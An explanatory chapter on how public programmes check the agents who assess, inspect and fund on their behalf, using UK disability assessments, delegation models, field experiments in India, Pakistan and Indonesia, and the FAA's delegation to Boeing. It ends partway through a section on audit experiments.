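# Checks on agents who assess, inspect and fund on behalf of a public programme

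## Who decides for whom in a public programme

Governments rely on others to carry out most public programmes. A ministry may decide that disabled people should receive a cash benefit, or that factories should keep within a pollution limit, but others assess the claims, inspect the factories and release the money. The principal, in economists' terms, is the body that sets the goal and grants the authority to act on it. The agent is the person, firm, lower government or AI system that decides or acts on the principal's behalf. Agents usually know things that the principal does not, and they have aims of their own, so principals use checks such as rules, audits, appeals and terms of payment.

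### A disability claim

Personal Independence Payment (PIP) is the main disability benefit in England and Wales. It pays between £30.30 and £194.60 a week, according to the broadcaster LBC's *Process for claiming disability benefit is too 'complex' and 'dehumanising'*. About 4 million people were entitled to it in April 2026, according to the interim report of the Timms Review, a government inquiry set up after a parliamentary debate in 2025.

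A claimant fills in a questionnaire about daily life and returns it, with any medical evidence, to the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). If the claim needs an assessment, DWP passes it to a private company. A nurse, physiotherapist or other health professional employed by the company usually questions the claimant by telephone, by video or in person. For each of 12 everyday activities, such as preparing food or moving around, the health professional recommends the description that fits the claimant best, and each description carries points. Eight points for daily living or for mobility bring the standard rate, and twelve bring the enhanced rate. A DWP case manager then reads the health professional's report and the other evidence and makes the decision. Under DWP's *PIP assessment guide part 1*, health professionals "will not liaise directly" with case managers, whose queries go through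 a third official.

DWP is the principal here, and the company, the health professional and the case manager are agents. The claimant is the client, meaning the person or firm that an agent's decision is about. The case manager is also a checker, meaning an agent whose task is to verify another agent's work for the principal. A principal has to worry about a checker's diligence as much as any other agent's.

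The case manager formally decides a PIP claim, but the assessor's recommendation nearly always stands. UK Parliament's *Personal Independent Payments (PIP) and reassessments*, a letter from a committee of MPs to the responsible minister, notes that the points awarded in 2021–22 matched the assessor's in 478,000 cases, nearly nine in ten. *DWP's own figures prove PIP decision making is a sham*, from the advocacy site Benefits and Work, quotes a departmental disclosure that case managers departed from the recommended descriptions in 22,000 of 679,000 cases, or about 3%, in the year to January 2024. These figures don't prove that decision making is a sham because, as the MPs pointed out, a high rate of agreement could mean that the assessments are good or that nobody examines them thoroughly. Finding out which is true would require a fresh assessment of some of the same claimants.

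The arrangement may soon change. In November 2026, the Timms Review's final report found that PIP was no longer fit for purpose. In DWP's *Timms Review of Personal Independence Payment* (2026), the government promised a White Paper, a formal statement of planned policy, for the new year.

### What principals hand over, and why

Principals delegate tasks such as assessing eligibility, inspecting work and releasing funds. An inspector, who may be an official or a private certifier, visits a factory, a building site or a renovated house and reports whether it meets the standard. On funding, Leruth and Paul (2007), in *A Principal-Agent Theory Approach to Public Expenditure Management Systems in Developing Countries*, treat a finance ministry as the principal and a health or education ministry as its agent, which receives a budget in exchange for a promised programme. They cite a survey in Uganda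 which found that only 13% of the non-salary money earmarked for primary schools in 1991–95 reached its intended beneficiaries. Officials spent most of the rest on purposes unrelated to education or took it for private gain.

Authority often passes through several parties. Central government may pass it to local government, as when American states decide food-assistance claims and report their own error rates to the federal government, or government may pass it to a contractor. Benefits and Work's *238 complaints against PIP and UC assessors, zero disciplinary action* lists Ingeus, Capita, Maximus and Serco as the firms that now assess disability claims for DWP. Building programmes, such as the British home-insulation scheme, commonly add subcontractors. Everyone in the middle of the chain is an agent to the party above and a principal to the party below. Small losses compound along the chain.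 If each of four links carries out the principal's wishes in 90% of cases, and the errors are independent and never cancel out, the original principal's wishes are carried out in about 66% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

Principals accept this risk partly because of the number of cases. The National Audit Office's *Transforming health assessments for disability benefits* (2023) cites the department's estimate that 1.9 million disability benefit claims needed assessments and decisions in 2019–20, at a cost of £1.1 billion, including £410 million for the contracted assessments. Each claim's assessment therefore cost roughly £216, little more than a week of PIP at the highest rate. But a second full assessment of every claim would add another £410 million, so principals tend to check samples.

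The other reason is that officials lack the necessary knowledge. An official with only a file cannot see how a claimant gets up from a chair. Someone with enough clinical training to understand what they see and hear has to meet the claimant.

### What the principal cannot see

Delegating to someone better informed creates two problems for the principal, hidden action and hidden knowledge. Hidden action is conduct by the agent that the principal does not observe. A DWP case manager cannot tell from a tidy report whether the assessor read all the medical papers or skimmed them. Hidden knowledge, which many economists call hidden information, is something the agent knows about the case or the conditions that the principal does not, such as how a claimant moved or hesitated during the consultation.

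If a claimant wants to tell the assessor something in confidence and off the record, DWP requires the assessor to explain that it cannot count towards the decision, because the case manager would have no access to it. The rule keeps the decision reviewable, but it means ignoring facts that may be true and relevant.

The two blind spots do most harm together. In Leruth and Paul's model, an agency's output x depends on outside conditions θ and on its effort e:

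x = α(θ, e)

The finance ministry sees output x but not the conditions θ or the agent's effort e. Suppose that a vaccination team can reach 80 children a day when the roads are dry and 40 when they are flooded. If the team reports 40, the ministry cannot tell whether it worked a full day on flooded roads or half a day on dry ones. If ψ(e) is the burden of effort to the agent, the half-day team gains ψ(1) − ψ(½), which Leruth and Paul call a cheating rent. They extend the idea from idleness to corruption, because an agency can also divert money in good conditions and still deliver the output of a bad year. In the longer working-paper version, Leruth and Paul (2006) point out that a poor vaccination rate may mean that the vaccine money got lost or, more innocently, that the health ministry put its effort into other things and did them efficiently.

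### Why agents diverge

Divergence is the gap between what the agent does and what the principal would have chosen with the agent's knowledge. An assessor therefore does not diverge by scoring a claimant higher than the paper evidence warrants when the consultation revealed a difficulty that the papers missed.

Some divergence comes from different interests. The principal wants accurate decisions, while the agent may want income, a quiet day or a finished caseload. A former assessor whom the Big Issue calls Lia, a trained nurse who joined the contractor Atos in 2022, described the work as "about numbers" and was under pressure to complete more assessments each day. This is one person's account, though it fits the incentives of a firm that has to process many cases. In the worst case, different interests lead to collusion, in which the agent agrees with a client or a checker to hide something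 from the principal.

Agents also depart from the principal's wishes because they believe the principal is wrong. *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980), a study of teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal with the public face to face, gives an example from American veterans' hospitals. Their rules barred doctors from treating outpatients, except for tests and similar care before an expected admission. Doctors put many patients on the pre-admission list, very few of whom were ever admitted. When the system began to allow outpatient care openly, one hospital's new outpatient programme took 148 patients in five months, its pre-admission list fell from 122 to 73, and 51 patients moved straight from the list to the programme. Lipsky infers that the doctors had been using the exception to give the treatment they thought right. They gained little by it, and many of their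 patients were presumably better off.

Staff can also do harm by acting on professional or personal conviction. In December 1968 the Boston Housing Authority, under federal pressure to integrate its housing projects by race, adopted a rule that staff should offer applicants places only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates. Many employees disagreed with the rule and wanted to go on favouring their traditional clients, who were poor, elderly white people. They told those applicants how to qualify as emergencies, while other people's files went missing. Housing managers also failed to report vacancies, and the plan did not work.

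The remaining source of error is lack of skill or time. *PIP assessments leaving claimants with "anxiety" and assessors quitting*, by the charity Epilepsy Action, cites a DWP study in which about 52% of assessors left in 2021 and around 40% of recruits left during training. With turnover this high, many assessors will be beginners, who make mistakes even when they share the principal's aims.

Wrong decisions look much the same to the ministry whichever of these causes is behind them, but the remedies differ. A financial penalty may move an assessor who cuts corners, but it does little for one who lacks training and may drive that person out. Training would not have changed the minds of the Boston housing staff. Causes can also combine. Lipsky notes that the housing authority was so swamped with applications that it could not supervise staff properly, which gave those who disliked the rule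 an opportunity to act on their views.

### What divergence costs

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, gave the standard account of these costs. Their subject was the company manager who runs a business with other people's money, but they held that the same problem exists in government bureaus and at every level of an organisation. They split agency cost into three parts:

agency cost = M + B + R

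M is monitoring, what the principal spends to limit divergence. Jensen and Meckling include budget limits, pay policies and operating rules in this, as well as observation. B is bonding, what the agent spends to guarantee good conduct or to ensure that the principal is compensated. R is the residual loss, the money value of the divergence that remains after both sides have done all the worthwhile monitoring and bonding.

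In the PIP system, the department monitors assessors by reviewing their reports. Contractors come closest to bonding when they train, approve and audit their own assessors under DWP's *PIP assessment guide part 3*, although they do this because the department requires it. The residual loss consists of awards to people who do not qualify and refusals to people who do.

Because R falls as M rises, a principal who wants the lowest total should add monitoring only while an extra pound spent on it reduces residual loss by more than a pound, and stop where −∂R/∂M = 1. Some divergence will normally remain at that point, and removing it would cost more than it would save.

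Applying this rule requires a value for R, and in a public programme that value is open to dispute. A wrongful award at the highest rate costs the department about £10,100 a year. A wrongful refusal saves the department the same sum, which the claimant loses. The claimant's loss enters the calculation only if the principal counts the claimant's welfare among its goals. A ministry concerned only with its budget will therefore look for wrongful awards and neglect wrongful refusals.

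### What is different about public agents

Public agents often answer to several principals who want different things, whereas a company's shareholders broadly agree that they want the firm to be worth more. Leruth and Paul note that parliament, a minister or the finance ministry could each count as the principal of the same officials. Congress wanted the veterans' hospitals to provide care, keep strict control of costs and avoid competing with private doctors, and the rule against outpatients resulted from this mix of aims. When principals disagree, an agent can defend almost any decision by citing what one of them wants.

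Results are also hard to measure. Leruth and Paul would ideally judge a ministry by a mix of its outputs and their effects, but many developing countries have adequate data only on inputs, such as money spent. Richer countries have a similar problem. No instrument can measure how many points a PIP claimant deserves, and an independent tribunal rules on what the correct decision should have been only for claimants who appeal.

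Pay and dismissal, the usual tools of a private employer, are weaker in government. A company can give its directors bonuses or shares, but Leruth and Paul caution that this approach does not always transfer to the public sector. Lipsky observes that civil service rules and union agreements give staff ways to withhold cooperation. Contracting out does not necessarily restore the tools, since the department then manages a firm, which manages the assessor. Benefits and Work counted 238 complaints against assessors, none of which led to disciplinary action. The cases were closed through "reflective learning". The underlying report gave almost no detail of the complaints, so it is impossible to say how many warranted stronger action.

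Discretion is the range of decisions that an agent may take without asking. Lipsky's central argument is that the decisions and routines of front-line workers effectively become the policy they are supposed to carry out. Legislators and senior officials set benefit levels and eligibility categories. Within such limits, a police officer chooses whose offence to overlook, and a prison guard decides what counts as "silent insolence".

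Lipsky doubts that governments can remove this discretion. Many front-line situations are too complicated to script, and the public wants teachers and judges to respond to the individual in front of them. Discretion also supports workers' self-respect and encourages clients to believe that the worker can help. Adding rules may even backfire. Welfare regulations had become so long, and changed so often, that staff could follow only the most basic of them. Workers with heavy caseloads also invent shortcuts to get through the day, and managers may tolerate those that break official policy because the agency could not function without them. Lipsky thought in 1980 that society was not prepared to leave decisions about people to machines.

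### Checks by when they act

If agents keep their discretion, principals have to check how they use it. One old way is to divide the decision between people. Fama and Jensen (1983) proposed that organisations whose decision-makers do not bear the financial risk survive partly because some people initiate and implement decisions while others ratify and monitor them. PIP similarly has an assessor who recommends and a case manager who ratifies, but a case manager who agrees 97% of the time may add little.

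Other checks come after the decision. An audit compares a sample of an agent's decisions or reports with the evidence, and a back-check independently repeats an inspection or measurement to test the first inspector. Political scientists call this kind of oversight "police patrols", and oversight that relies on complaints or appeals from the people affected "fire alarms". The two can reinforce each other if the agent who made a mistake learns of the successful appeal. In September 2026, the emerging recommendations of the Timms Review (2026) included stronger auditing of the assessment companies and a way to pass lessons from appeals back to assessors.

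| When the check acts | Main checks | Example in a PIP claim |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | Limits on discretion; selection and training of agents; rules on who appoints and pays the checker | Fixed descriptions and points for 12 activities; assessors must be registered health professionals |
| During the decision | Approval by a second person; tracking of the work | A case manager reviews the assessor's report before making an award |
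| After the decision | Audits and back-checks; complaints and appeals; payment by results | A different case manager reconsiders a disputed decision, and the claimant can then go to a tribunal |

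## How much discretion to give the local agent

Limits on discretion apply before the agent decides anything. A ministry can let local officers award whatever they think right, set one figure for everybody, or set a range and let officers choose within it. The best option depends on how much more the officer knows than the ministry and how far their aims differ. Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, trace the economic theory of this choice to Holmström's 1984 work.

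### A model of delegation

Suppose a ministry pays grants of up to £10,000 for repairs to damaged houses, and a local officer visits each house. Let ω (omega) be the grant the ministry would choose if it saw the house, on a scale from 0 to 1, so that 0.5 means £5,000. Every value of ω is equally likely, and only the officer sees it. The officer wants to pay ω + b, where b is the officer's bias. If b = 0.2, the officer wants to give every household £2,000 more than the ministry would. If the officer pays d, the ministry's loss is the squared error, (d − ω)², so one large error is worse than several small ones that add up to the same amount.

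Under full delegation the officer pays ω + b every time. The error is always b, and the loss is b².

A fixed central rule pays every household the same amount. The best fixed payment is the average, 0.5, and the expected loss is then the variance of ω:

∫₀¹ (0.5 − ω)² dω = 1/12 ≈ 0.083

Full delegation beats the rule when b² is below 1/12, or b is below about 0.29. A flat £5,000 grant does more damage than an officer who overpays by £2,000, but less than one who overpays by £3,000. The cut-off is lower when the cases are more alike. If every right grant lay between £4,500 and £5,500, the flat grant would beat any officer who overpaid by more than about £290.

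Delegation with a ceiling does better than either. Let the officer pay anything up to c. When ω is below c − b, the ceiling does not bind, the officer pays ω + b, and the loss is b². When ω is above c − b, the officer would like to go over the ceiling and pays c, so the loss is (c − ω)². The expected loss over all values of ω is

L(c) = b²(c − b) + ∫ (c − ω)² dω, with the integral running from c − b to 1

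L(c) = b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3

As the ceiling rises, this loss changes at the rate b² − (1 − c)². The best ceiling is c = 1 − b, where that rate is zero. The loss is then b² − (4/3)b³.

For b = 0.2 the best ceiling is 0.8, or £8,000. In 60% of cases the ceiling does not bind and the loss is 0.040, as under full delegation. In the other 40%, the right grant lies between £6,000 and £10,000. The officer pays £8,000, the average of the right grants for those houses, and the loss is 0.013. The overall loss is 0.029.

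| Bias b | Full delegation | Fixed rule | Best ceiling | Loss with that ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.083 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.083 | 0.8 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.7 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.160 | 0.083 | 0.6 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.5 | 0.083 |

At b = 0.5 the officer always pays the maximum, so the ceiling is equivalent to the fixed rule. Below that point, some discretion is better than none, even for officers too biased for full delegation. Alonso and Matouschek (2004), in *Relational Delegation*, found that a threshold of this kind is also optimal when the bias is small in a more complicated setting, where a principal deals with a succession of better-informed but biased agents.

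### Caps and approval thresholds

In practice, the model's ceiling is a spending cap. Under the £8,000 cap, the average overpayment falls from £2,000 to £1,200. Houses that need less than £6,000 still get £2,000 too much, but those that need more than £8,000 get up to £2,000 too little, so part of the saving comes from underfunding the worst-damaged houses.

A cap also makes grants bunch at the maximum. In the example, 40% of all grants are exactly £8,000. An unbiased officer under the same cap would pay £8,000 in 20% of cases, because that many houses need at least that much, so an auditor can count only the excess over 20% as evidence of bias.

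An approval threshold is a softer version, in which the officer can pay up to £8,000 alone but needs a second person's consent to pay more. This can allow enough money to repair the worst-damaged houses, provided the second person can find out what the repairs cost and has no reason to obstruct them. Either condition can fail, and even a good approver adds delay.

Some agents want to do too little rather than too much. An inspector who dislikes confrontation may visit too few factories, and a contractor may prefer the cheapest treatment for every patient. The same algebra then produces a floor, such as a minimum number of inspections a year.

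The ministry must choose the limit without knowing b exactly. If it sets the £8,000 cap for everyone, a perfectly aligned officer causes a loss of only 0.003, but an officer with b = 0.4 causes a loss of 0.088, slightly more than the flat grant would. A single cap therefore causes little loss where most officers are close to the ministry's aims, but it protects poorly against the few who are far from them.

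### Agents who share the principal's aims

The model's best ceiling rises from 0.6 for an officer with b = 0.4 to 0.9 for one with b = 0.1. The general idea, which political scientists call the ally principle, is that a principal should delegate to the agent whose aims are closest to its own and give that agent more discretion. It is one reason ministers appoint people they trust and some programmes try to recruit motivated staff.

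The principle depends on conditions that the simple model assumes. Theorists derive it for agents who know exactly what their decisions will do. In *Spatial Models of Delegation*, Bendor and Meirowitz (2004) showed that surprisingly many results in this literature depend on the assumption that uncertainty is the same whichever policy the agent picks. Few depended on the principal's dislike of risk, which had received more attention. They also linked delegation to the cost of acquiring expertise, monitoring, the principal's ability to commit itself, and the number of principals.

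Differences in competence can overturn the principle. If an officer also makes random errors with variance s², the loss from full delegation becomes b² + s². A loyal beginner with b = 0.1 and s = 0.2 causes a loss of 0.05, while an expert with twice the bias and no random error causes a loss of 0.04, so the ministry should choose the expert. Expertise also takes effort to acquire, and an agent who shares the ministry's aims but doesn't visit the houses is of little use to it. Where several principals disagree, as members of Congress did over the veterans' hospitals, an agent allied with one may oppose another.

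The ally principle can also fail when cases fall into a few distinct types. Suppose a house needs either no grant or the full £10,000, and the ministry allows only those two payments. An officer who would like to overpay by £1,000 and one who would like to overpay by £4,000 will both choose correctly, because for an undamaged house £0 is closer than £10,000 to what either wants to pay. The ministry therefore gains nothing by choosing the officer with the smaller bias. In a model with a finite number of cases, Anesi and Seidmann found that the ally principle fails for small changes in bias when the bias is intermediate, and that the principal may then prefer an amateur to an expert. As the number of possible cases grows, their results converge on Holmström's.

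### Rules about whom to inspect

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a minimum number of inspections for polluting plants. The law prescribed such a minimum for each plant, but the state's pollution control board had too few inspectors to meet it and chose which plants to visit. This discretion can hide favouritism or idleness, but it can also let the board send its few inspectors to the plants that most need a visit.

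*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that helped to run the experiment, describes a sample of 960 high-polluting plants in three districts. The researchers randomly assigned 481 plants to extra inspections, so the board's judgement played no part in which plants got them, and left 479 as a comparison group. Each plant in the first group was to have one inspection in the first quarter of the year and a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year on average. The board's own engineers and scientists carried out the inspections (a separate experiment in Gujarat, published in 2013, dealt with private auditors).

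The number of inspections more than doubled, but compliance with the pollution limits rose only slightly. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, attribute the weak effect to poor targeting, because the random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the board chose. Left to itself, the board inspected half of the plants less than once a year but might inspect those it expected to be dirtiest ten times a year.

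The experiment changed both the number of inspections and who chose the plants, so the raw comparison cannot separate the two effects. Duflo and colleagues used a statistical model to separate them. In their simulations, inspections that the board assigned cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. But the model assumes that the board targets its inspections to reduce pollution as much as possible. In the delegation model's terms, this sets the board's bias over targeting close to zero, which favours discretion. The finding that random visits caught fewer extreme violators does not depend on that assumption, and it is good evidence that the board knew something useful.

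Duflo and colleagues judged the board's information about plants' pollution to be poor, however, and concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions. The value of discretion depends on how much the agent knows, so a principal may gain more by giving inspectors better measurements than by changing the rules on where they go.

### When the approver diverges more than the agent

The delegation model has one agent, but many public programmes add an approver, whose aims may be worse than the agent's. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) tested this with the government of Punjab, a Pakistani province of 110 million people. Each government office there has a procurement officer who buys supplies such as paper and cleaning products. Before the supplier is paid, the officer must send the paperwork to the accountant general's office, a federal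 agency, which can delay payment by asking for more documents. Officers told the researchers that incomplete paperwork would hurt their careers more often than overpaying would, although the government's stated aim was value for money.

The researchers randomly divided 688 offices in 26 districts into four groups, and 587 took part. One group got more autonomy. Its officers could spend 100,000 rupees, about $1,000, in cash without prior approval, and a checklist limited the documents that the accountant general could demand for other purchases. In a second group, a committee ranked the officers on value for money and paid bonuses of two months' salary to the top 7.5%, one month's to the next 22.5% and half a month's to the next 45%. A third group got both, and the fourth got neither. The bonuses began in the first year and the autonomy in the second.

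The researchers recorded the exact type of each item in more than 21,000 purchases of 25 standard goods so that they could compare prices for similar items. Autonomy cut prices by 8–9% without changing what the offices bought. Bonuses cut them by about 3%, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. The autonomy group saved six times as much as the bonus group, enough to run five schools. The bonuses still returned 45% on their cost, because the small percentage saving applied to a lot of spending.

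To explain why removing a check saved money, Bandiera and colleagues built a model in which each officer and approver is either aligned with the public interest or misaligned because of corruption or laziness. They illustrate it with the following prices, where 100 is the lowest price a supplier will accept.

| | No approver | Aligned approver | Misaligned approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned officer | 100 | 100 | 135 |
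| Misaligned officer | 123 | 113 | 138 |

A good approver restrains a bad officer and lowers the price from 123 to 113. A bad approver has a much larger effect on a good officer, raising the price from 100 to 135, because the approver wants a bribe or suppliers charge extra for late payment. Two bad officials are worse than one because each takes a share.

Suppose that half of the officers and half of the approvers are misaligned, and that they are paired at random. The average price is 121.5 with approval and 111.5 without it. If half of the officers are still misaligned, approval pays for itself only when fewer than one in six approvers is. An approver who is as likely to be misaligned as the officer raises the average price, so the principal needs one who is clearly better.

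The researchers judged each district office of the accountant general by the share of its purchase approvals that came in June, the last month of the financial year. Unspent budgets lapse after June, so a high share suggests that the office stalls. Autonomy had no effect on prices where the June share was below 22%, but cut them by up to 20% where approvers stalled most. Bonuses, by contrast, cut prices by 6% where approvers were prompt. That effect shrank to nothing once the June share reached 48%, because officers had no control over the delays that kept prices high.

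This is the experiment's most informative result, but it is less secure than the average effect of autonomy. The researchers thought of the comparison only while the experiment was under way, and the June share does not show whether an approver is corrupt or just slow. The average effect, though, comes from small purchases of standard goods. All the officers, including those in the comparison group, had to enter their purchases in an online system, and the researchers checked entries by visiting offices at random. The experiment therefore shows the effect of giving officers more freedom while recording their prices. The effect might be different without a record, especially for a road or a hospital, where overpaying is easier to hide.

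Bandiera and colleagues also cite a cross-country study by Bosio and colleagues (2020), which found that laws restricting procurement are effective in most low-income countries and harmful in richer ones. Pakistan is not rich, so income is at best a rough guide to whether a country's approvers are better than its officers.

### A formula or the neighbours' judgement

Anti-poverty programmes must choose between rules and discretion when they decide which households to help. In many developing countries most poor people work informally and have no records of their earnings, so a ministry cannot check their incomes. One solution is a formula called a proxy means test, which predicts a household's consumption from assets that are hard to hide. The formula leaves local people no discretion. Another solution is to let villagers decide, since they know who has fallen ill or lost work. The usual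 fear is elite capture, in which village leaders steer the money to themselves and their relatives.

*Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012) compared two ways of identifying poor households in an experiment across 640 Indonesian villages. Some villages used a formula, others had villagers rank every household from richest to poorest, and the rest used a hybrid of the two methods. The researchers counted a household as poor if its consumption per person was below two dollars a day, adjusted for local prices.

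By that standard the villagers and the hybrid did somewhat worse than the formula, though not by enough to significantly change a typical programme's effect on poverty. The villagers seemed to have a different idea of poverty, and elite capture did not explain the gap in performance. In the working-paper version, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2010) report that the community's choices matched villagers' own assessments of how well off they were more closely than consumption did. People were also more satisfied with the results where the community had chosen.

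Whether the villagers' aims differed from the ministry's depends on what the ministry wanted. If the goal was to reach households with low consumption, the villagers had a small bias and the formula was the better choice. If consumption was only a convenient measure of hardship, the villagers may have been correcting it with knowledge that the ministry lacked. The delegation model assumes that everyone agrees on what ω means, and here they did not, so accuracy against the ministry's own measure cannot settle how much discretion to give. A ministry that cares about consent also has reason to accept a slightly less accurate list that people regard as fair.

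### Granting and withdrawing authority in steps

A principal can also adjust discretion over time as it learns about the agent. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has done this with the aircraft maker Boeing. Before an airline can receive a new aircraft, the aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it is safe to operate. Since 2009 the FAA has run the Organization Designation Authorization programme, under which selected employees of a manufacturer inspect aircraft and issue certificates on its behalf. The FAA is the principal and the employee is the agent. Boeing is the client, because the certificate is for its aircraft, but it also pays the agent's salary.

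The FAA took back Boeing's power to certify 737 MAX aircraft in November 2019, after two of them had crashed within five months. It did the same for the 787 in February 2022, because of production faults. The agency said in a statement that it wanted to confirm that Boeing's improvements to 787 manufacturing were effective (Michigan Public, 2022).

The FAA had no clear test for giving the authority back to Boeing. DOT OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), a report by the transportation department's inspector general, says that officials began a request to return it in August 2023, after more than 900 inspections by FAA staff. The official who drafted the request thought quality had steadily improved. When the inspector general's staff analysed the same official's data for the 737, they found that the average number of problems per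 inspection had risen by 0.091 a month, or nearly three more per aircraft between December 2020 and July 2023. More thorough inspectors could account for some of that rise, but the data did not support the claim of improvement. For the 787, the FAA had data from only three inspections.

The officials behind the request also did not know that colleagues were investigating complaints of undue pressure on Boeing's delegated inspectors. Of the 34 such allegations that the inspector general reviewed, 15 had gone unresolved for more than a year. Pressure is most likely at the final inspection, because the certificate is the last thing Boeing needs before it can deliver a plane. The officials did have one good argument. They could not tell whether Boeing's remedies for the pressure worked until Boeing's employees were doing final inspections again, and any principal that withdraws all discretion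 has the same difficulty in learning how its agent would use it.

In January 2024, before senior officials had approved the request, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Four bolts that should have held it were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft in October 2023. At that time only FAA employees could issue certificates for the 737 MAX, so FAA staff had passed this one. The FAA had taken back the final decision, but its staff still did not know what had happened earlier on the factory floor.

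The FAA responded by limiting Boeing to 38 aircraft of the 737 family a month until October 2025. It also fined the company $3.1 million. According to Infobae's *Boeing pagó una multa de USD 3,1 millones por fallas de seguridad* (2026), one of the violations behind the fine was that a Boeing employee had pressed a delegated inspector to approve a 737 MAX to meet the delivery schedule, even though the inspector had already found that the aircraft did not meet the standards. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who led a Senate investigation of the accident, argued that Boeing could easily absorb such fines as a cost of business.

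The FAA returned certification authority to Boeing in two steps. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the agency issued certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks (FAA 2025). This addressed the officials' earlier difficulty, because the agency could observe Boeing's inspectors at work and still have its own results for comparison. In July 2026 the agency announced that, in eight months of data, production quality findings were comparable whoever issued the certificates, and it returned the task to Boeing in full from 20 July (FAA 2026).

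The alternating weeks were an improvement on 2023, when the case for returning authority rested on one official's reading of the data, but they were a weaker test than a back-check of the same aircraft by FAA staff. Two sets of inspectors can get similar results because both miss the same defects, as happened with the missing bolts. Boeing also knew whose week it was. The inspector general had recommended specific, measurable criteria for the return, but the July announcement gave neither defect counts nor a threshold that Boeing had to meet.

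The FAA has kept more control over other tasks. It continues to audit Boeing's production and plans to move inspectors from the final certificate to earlier stages of assembly, where a missing bolt is easier to see. When it approved the design of the 737 MAX 7 in August 2026, the FAA itself performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls and other safety-critical areas (FAA, 2026). It certified the larger MAX 10 in October, and CAPA - Centre for Aviation's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026) describes the MAX 10 as the first commercial aircraft certified to the full extent of a 2020 law that tightened the process. Boeing's new 737 assembly line, the North Line, cleared a regulatory hurdle in November, but according to Johnsson and Ostrower's *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (2026), the company must still complete an FAA audit before the line can start deliveries.

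## Audits: how many, of whom, and how predictable

Audits usually cover only a sample of an agent's decisions, but they can improve the rest too. An agent who cannot predict which decisions will be audited has a reason to take care over all of them, provided that auditors are likely to find problems and that the agent is worse off when they do.

### The deterrence condition

Let g be what an agent gains from a false report. An auditor examines the report with probability p and, having examined it, finds the falsehood with probability q. The agent then loses F, which covers everything that follows from discovery, such as repayment, a fine, a lost contract or public disgrace. On average the false report is worth g − p·q·F to the agent, so an agent who thinks only of the money will be honest if

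p·q·F ≥ g

Suppose a contractor can gain £500 by claiming for work it did not do, discovery would cost it £5,000, and auditors detect 80% of the false claims they examine. To remove the expected gain from a false claim, the ministry has to audit at least 500/(0.8 × 5,000), or 12.5%, of claims. If auditors detected only 20% of the false claims they examined, it would have to audit at least half of all claims.

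Repayment alone is a weak deterrent. If the contractor only has to return the £500, F equals g, so p·q must be 1. The ministry would have to audit every claim, with auditors who never miss anything.

The economist Gary Becker concluded in 1968 that fines should be as high as possible, because a high fine allows the principal to audit less and audits cost more than fines. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* (Buechel and Muehlheusser, 2014) lists several objections by later writers: some offenders cannot pay, some spend money on avoiding detection, and the punishment should reflect the seriousness of the offence.

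Auditors sometimes wrongly accuse honest contractors. If this happens with probability e in an audit, honest contractors also face an expected penalty, and the condition becomes p·(q − e)·F ≥ g. With e = 0.1, the audit rate in the example has to rise from 12.5% to 14.3%, and each honest claim costs the contractor an average of £71 in undeserved penalties. Doubling the fine would halve the necessary audit rate, but each wrongly accused contractor would lose twice as much.

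Agents differ in how much they can gain by cheating, so a given audit rate deters some and not others. Suppose 1,000 contractors have possible gains spread evenly from zero to £5,000, the penalty is £5,000, and audits always detect cheating. At an audit rate of 20%, contractors who could gain less than £1,000 stay honest. The other 800 cheat, and the auditors catch 160 of them. At 80%, only 200 cheat, and the auditors again catch 160.

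A ministry that sees only the number of detections cannot tell these situations apart. If it pays an audit team by that number, the team will choose the 20% rate because it earns the same reward for less work. Buechel and Muehlheusser proved that when several audit rates produce the same number of detections, payment by detections can bring about only the lowest, provided the auditors have no personal interest in compliance. In the example, detections peak at 250 when the audit rate is 50%, so no such payment would induce the team to audit more than half of the claims.

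### When the only penalty is dismissal

Many public agents face no fine, and the worst that can happen to them is losing their job. Gary Becker and George Stigler worked out in 1974 what this implies for pay. Suppose that an inspector earns w, could earn v elsewhere, and receives the offer of a bribe b. To keep the algebra short, let p now stand for the whole probability of discovery. An inspector who takes the bribe keeps the job and the money with probability 1 − p. Otherwise the inspector loses both and earns v. Honesty pays if

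w ≥ (1 − p)(w + b) + p·v

which rearranges to

w − v ≥ b(1 − p)/p

If the chance of discovery is 20% and the bribe is £100, the job must pay £400 more than the inspector could earn elsewhere. This agrees with the deterrence condition, because an inspector who is caught loses both the £400 premium and the £100 bribe, and a 20% chance of losing £500 exactly offsets the £100 gain.

The necessary premium rises steeply as discovery becomes less likely, from £100 when the chance is 50% to £1,900 when it is 5%. The principal must pay it to every inspector, including those who would have been honest anyway, so good auditing saves on wages. The formula covers a single bribe in a single period. An inspector who expects to keep a well-paid job for years has more to lose, so a smaller annual premium is enough.

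### Village roads in Indonesia

Raising p may achieve little if the auditors themselves take bribes, because the money then passes from one official to another. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) ran a randomised experiment in 608 villages on the Indonesian island of Java to test whether audits work in such a setting. Each village was about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel, using a government grant of about $8,800. An elected village team bought the materials and hired the workers. It received the money in three instalments and had to account for its spending at an open village meeting before the second and third.

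A village normally had about a 4% chance of an audit by the government's audit agency. Olken raised the chance to 100% in 283 villages and told the villages after the budget was fixed but before construction began. The auditors would inspect the accounts and the road and read out their findings at a village meeting.

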